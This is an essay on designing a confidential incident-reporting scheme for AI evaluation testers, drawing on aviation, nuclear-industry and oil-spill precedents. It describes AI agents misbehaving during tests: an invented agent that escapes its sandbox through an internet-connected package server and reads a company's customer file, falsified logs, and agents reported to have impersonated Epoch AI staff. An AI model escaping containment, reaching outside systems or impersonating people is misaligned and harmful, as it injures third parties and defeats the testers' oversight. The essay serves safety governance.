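*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and pesticides. It describes each system along seven dimensions, which also work as a checklist for designing a new system. The last column applies them to AI testers.

| Dimension | Options | Choice for a testers' scheme |
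|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments | Individual testers, to the body's own staff |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and security faults in test environments |
| How far the danger has gone | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | All four, though most would be near misses |
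| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | De-identified lessons and public yearly totals |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people who expect to be punished will not volunteer their mistakes. A professional body usually has an ethics committee that can expel members, so that committee must never see the confidential reports.

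Near misses matter because they are so common. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a medical estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. The body would still have to tell testers what to report, preferably with examples such as an agent reaching a system outside its test, a falsified log, or a task that nobody could complete by the intended method. Confidential reports suit these cases better than anonymous ones because staff can ask the tester afterwards which setting was wrong.

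Wei and Heim warn that NASA's aviation scheme has not transferred well. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined the close-call system that NASA runs for them, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Labs compete harder than airlines do over what their engineers know, so they may be even less willing to join. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes also rely on labour unions as partners, and AI labs have almost no unions. A professional body could negotiate with a lab in a union's place, though the lab could refuse. It could also follow CROSS, the structural engineers' scheme, and invite reports from individuals without waiting for any company to join.

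### When a tester would report

A simple model shows what the body would have to change. A tester reports a failure when

b + i > qL

where b is the value the tester puts on preventing a repeat, i is the value of any protection gained by reporting, q is the chance that the employer identifies the tester, and L is what the tester then loses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester would give up $10,000 to stop another lab from repeating a failure. Losing the job would cost the tester $300,000 in salary and unvested shares. Twelve people worked on the test, the employer suspects them all equally, and the scheme offers no protection. The expected loss from disclosing the failure is $300,000 ÷ 12, or $25,000, which is more than $10,000, so the tester keeps quiet.

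The body could change this result by reducing L to below $120,000 with a legal fund and help finding another job. It could also reduce q to below 1 in 30 by hiding the tester's identity better. Finally, it could raise b by showing that earlier reports had led other labs to fix something, since few people will take a risk to file a report they expect no one to act on.

Protection is worth most to testers who caused the failure themselves. Suppose a tester left a network connection open and thinks there is a one in five chance that the lab will find out and impose a penalty worth $100,000. An agreement that waives the penalty for people who report is then worth $20,000 to the tester. This raises the left side of the formula to $30,000, so the tester reports. The waiver is worth nothing to a colleague who only saw the open connection, because they face no penalty.

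People do not calculate like this, and loyalty or embarrassment may matter more to them than money. But fear of identification is a leading reason people in other industries do not report. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. People may not act as they say they will in a survey, but a privilege like the one for hospitals would probably help. Testers will also judge q by what they have heard about the scheme, and a new scheme has no record of keeping secrets.

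### Hiding one person among twelve

Suppose a published report could equally have come from any of six labs. An outsider's guess would be right one time in six. If the details fit only two labs, the guess would be right half the time. A correct guess could embarrass the lab and give its managers a reason to look for the source.

The managers can identify the tester much more easily than the outsider can. They know which tests they ran, so they can recognise their own and need only search the team of twelve. They may also have clues, such as a team member who complained in a meeting or opened the logs late at night. If the clues leave three suspects, the tester's expected loss rises from $25,000 to $100,000.

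To make a tester harder to identify, editors can delay a report, pool it with others or remove details. With the invented numbers above, the tester needs to be among more than 30 equally likely suspects.

| Precaution | Chance of identification | Expected loss | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 12 | $25,000 | None |
| Waiting a year, until 40 people at the lab know about the failure | 1 in 40 | $7,500 | Other labs go a year without the warning |
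| Combining reports from three of the six labs | 1 in 24 | $12,500 | Readers wait for similar reports and lose what was peculiar to each |
| Removing details until the account fits four teams of twelve | 1 in 48 | $6,250 | Readers may be unable to reproduce the fault |

The figure for pooling assumes that all six labs have had a similar failure. Each lab then has an even chance of being the contributor's employer, which halves the original risk. Pooling alone is not enough, but it works well with a short delay. If 20 people at the lab know about the failure after three months, the chance of identifying the contributor falls to 1 in 40, the same as after a year's wait without pooling. Other labs would get the warning nine months sooner.

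Editors can remove details with little loss if they choose the right ones. Another tester rarely needs the lab's name, the date or the fictional target, but does need to know how the agent got out. The body could send that information to every lab within days as a one-line warning, such as a recommendation to check whether a particular kind of server forwards requests to the internet. The full account could follow months later.

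None of this would stop a lab from questioning its staff or examining their phones. A signed promise from the lab not to search for the testers who filed reports would protect them without making the reports less useful, but testers would have to believe it.

### One escape, three audiences

In this invented example, an agent escapes during a cybersecurity test at a lab. The test environment has no internet connection, but it has a server that supplies software packages. The testers think this server holds only stored copies, but it also fetches missing packages from outside. In run 31 of 200, the agent discovers this, uses the server to reach a small company's website and reads a customer file. Four days later, a tester finds the traffic in the logs and realises that the team copied the server's settings from an older test.

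If the lab agrees, the tester can describe all of this in a closed talk. Listeners who have accepted a disclosure agreement see the settings and the agent's steps, and can ask why nobody noticed for four days. Some will probably check their own servers that evening. The lab's lawyers can refuse permission, and may well do so while the small company could still sue. They could also approve the talk without the settings, which would make it entertaining but useless. Testers who were not in the room learn nothing unless the body later releases a recording.

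The tester could send a confidential report instead, though this might breach their contract unless the lab had joined the scheme. Two members of the body's staff would learn the tester's name and the whole story. A panel of experts would see a version that left out the lab, the model and the date. Readers would learn that a package server can give an agent a way out, and how to test for it. The tester might decide that the risk was too great and never send the report. The process could also stop later, if the staff asked for logs that the tester had no right to copy, or if the tester read the final text and thought colleagues would recognise it.

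The tester would need a restricted session if the test contained government secrets, perhaps because the simulated network copied a military one. Listeners with the right clearance could learn which weakness the agent exploited in that network and how it got out of the test environment. Foreign colleagues who run the same package server for other tests could not attend. An official could also refuse to clear the talk, or clear it too late for the conference. The fault in the package server has nothing to do with military secrets, so the tester should ask officials to clear that part separately for a wider audience.

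The small company is not in any of these audiences. A scheme that kept the breach secret would help the lab hide it from the victim. The body should ask whether the lab has told the company and, if not, give the company the facts without the tester's name. It would have to warn testers about this exception in advance, and some would then decide not to report. If the body also passed on reports of crimes with the reporter's name, as NASA does, it should state that an agent's unintended break-in does not count as a crime under this rule. Otherwise it could not protect the people with the most useful reports.

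### Peer reviews at nuclear plants

A talk or a report depends on one person's willingness to come forward. American nuclear utilities went further and opened their plants to inspectors from other utilities. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members are companies, so it is not an engineering society, but working engineers carry out many of its reviews.

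The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked in 2010. INPO reviewed each of 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that review alone. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

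INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president read the grades aloud to the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a closed room, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The grades affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities owned jointly, could see the grades and charged well-run plants less. It also expected its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, also made the plants in effect one another's insurers. Each utility therefore had a direct interest in how carefully the others ran their reactors, which explains the title of the main book on INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each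 Other*.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors but was not satisfied with the utility's response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the utility submitted a recovery plan, a panel that INPO had assembled condemned it, and several executives lost their jobs.

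Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and harsh private criticism rather than to federal authority. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with one nuclear plant and dozens of other plants, said he always knew what was happening at the nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal units. Ellis, a former head of INPO, also put chief executives first, but he listed insurance rates among the reasons too. The executives were probably so attentive partly because a bad plant could lose them money or their licence to operate. More than two years of private criticism had not been enough at Peach Bottom.

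INPO's secrecy kept some warnings from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had not issued a public warning because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. In the early 1980s the NRC had also cut one type of special inspection, from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. INPO's officials told the auditors that publishing its evaluations would make utilities defensive and less candid. They were probably right, but the NRC could have published its own warnings without releasing INPO's.

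INPO also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid. Lochbaum (2008) argues that because INPO's standards are higher than the legal minimum, a plant that breaks the law must already have fallen short of them, and INPO should have corrected it by then. His argument is sound, but it covers only INPO's failures. The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and radiation accidents, though the plants were also under close government regulation.

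Some of this would be easy to copy because there are few enough frontier labs for their chief executives to meet in one room. Borrowing reviewers from other labs would be a problem, because a Google engineer reviewing Anthropic's tests would see information valuable to Google. The commission expected similar trouble among oil companies. AI reviewers could instead come from public institutes, universities and evaluation firms, and could review only how labs isolate tests, monitor them and keep logs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing a developer's internal incidents, and METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. Those reviews are the closest AI equivalent to INPO's, but no lab's chief executive has to explain a poor grade to the other chief executives.

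The pressure from insurers and a regulator would be harder to reproduce. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that American car insurers fund honest safety ratings because they pay for the crashes. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers have been pulling back from AI, and insurers that won't cover a lab can't reward it with a lower premium. Congress could require labs to carry liability insurance, which might bring some insurers back.

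Several proposals from 2026 would create a regulator. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Labs would submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Lawfare has suggested building such a body from the Frontier Model Forum, which currently lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight. A review before release would come too late for failures that happen during testing, as OpenAI's did.

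### Objections to a professional body

Labs could capture the body by paying for it or by employing most of its members. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, lobbied against regulation while also writing safety standards that the government adopted. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". A society of individuals would be less exposed to capture, but IEEE's retreat from ethical support suggests that it could still happen.

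*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* replies that any scheme risks capture and that tech companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. That is true, but a scheme should still be designed to make capture difficult. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post about outside auditors, more practically suggests combining money from companies, governments and donors so that no funder is indispensable, and giving companies no seats on the board. A professional body could go further and take no money from labs. If it had 2,000 members, a scheme as expensive as CROSS would cost each of them about £375 a year, which most lab employees could afford.

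AI testing may not be a profession yet. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, said in September 2026 that the AI industry needed to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control and no established supply of certified assessors, and predicted that both would take years to build. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about evaluators' science and independence. These problems are good reasons not to license testers, but they shouldn't stop testers from comparing failures, which boiler engineers did long before they agreed on how to build a boiler.

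Some shared standards are already emerging from test failures. In October 2026 the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts, although no law required them to. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it and report fully afterwards. A professional body could adopt those three rules as the start of a code.

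Published details could help attackers, or teach future models how to escape if the text ends up in their training data. A summary of evaluators' discussions from the AI Security Institute treats what to share as an open question. The risk depends largely on the kind of detail. A warning that a package server may be connected to the internet mostly helps defenders, but a working method for breaking into a common program helps attackers until someone fixes the program. The body should send such a method privately to whoever can fix the flaw, and publish only the lesson about the test. It would sometimes misjudge which details were safe to publish, so it would need security specialists on its panel.

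Voluntary schemes can also help companies delay binding rules. The American Petroleum Institute spent years persuading regulators to rely on voluntary practices, and compulsory safety management for offshore drilling came only after the 2010 spill. Compulsory reporting can work well. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, still see an important role for voluntary initiatives, based on the record of aviation and nuclear power. A professional body could avoid becoming an excuse for delay by campaigning for compulsory reporting of serious incidents and publishing the number of near-miss reports it receives. A large number would strengthen the case for regulation.

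Government inspectors would do much of the work better than a professional body. They could demand logs that a lab wanted to hide, and could find failures that nobody had disclosed. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that companies currently either evaluate their own systems or choose who does. A government that could have only one of the two should choose inspectors, because a lab can ignore a professional body.

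Inspectors would still miss things that testers know. A log may record that an agent reached the internet, but not that a tester saw the warning and ignored it because a deadline was close. The tester is more likely to admit this to colleagues than to an official who can fine the lab. Inspectors also need expertise, and public agencies struggle to match the industry's pay. INPO avoided that problem in 2010 by paying its roughly 400 staff as much as the utilities would have.

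### Who could run it

METR has the most relevant experience, having worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it relies on labs for access to their models. It would also hear in confidence about failures at a lab it was officially reviewing, and would then have to act as if it knew nothing or risk exposing its source.

Britain's AI Security Institute does not depend on labs for money, but an American tester might hesitate to send an employer's secrets to a foreign government. The institute belongs to an international network of government institutes that publishes advice on evaluation. It describes a French contribution to that advice as covering what to test when time and money are short. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution from ISED, recommends that evaluators explain why they designed a test and where its results apply. The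 network would be a good place to agree on a standard form for failure reports, but not to keep testers' names.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass outside researchers' reports of flaws to every company affected. At present, many researchers tell only one developer or nobody. Such a centre could also carry urgent warnings from a testers' scheme, but it would mainly handle reports of flaws in AI systems, and testers also need to describe their own mistakes.

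The computing societies BCS and ACM look like better hosts. They have individual members and codes of ethics, and neither was set up to represent labs. They may have few people who understand frontier testing, but they could recruit a panel from METR, the public institutes, universities and former lab staff. Like the two British institutions behind CROSS, they could also jointly own a small separate company to keep reporters' names out of the societies' own offices.

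The new company could start by holding a yearly closed workshop on failures that labs had already published and accepting confidential reports only about faults in test environments. Testers could then see whether it kept those reports confidential before they trusted it with one that could get them fired.
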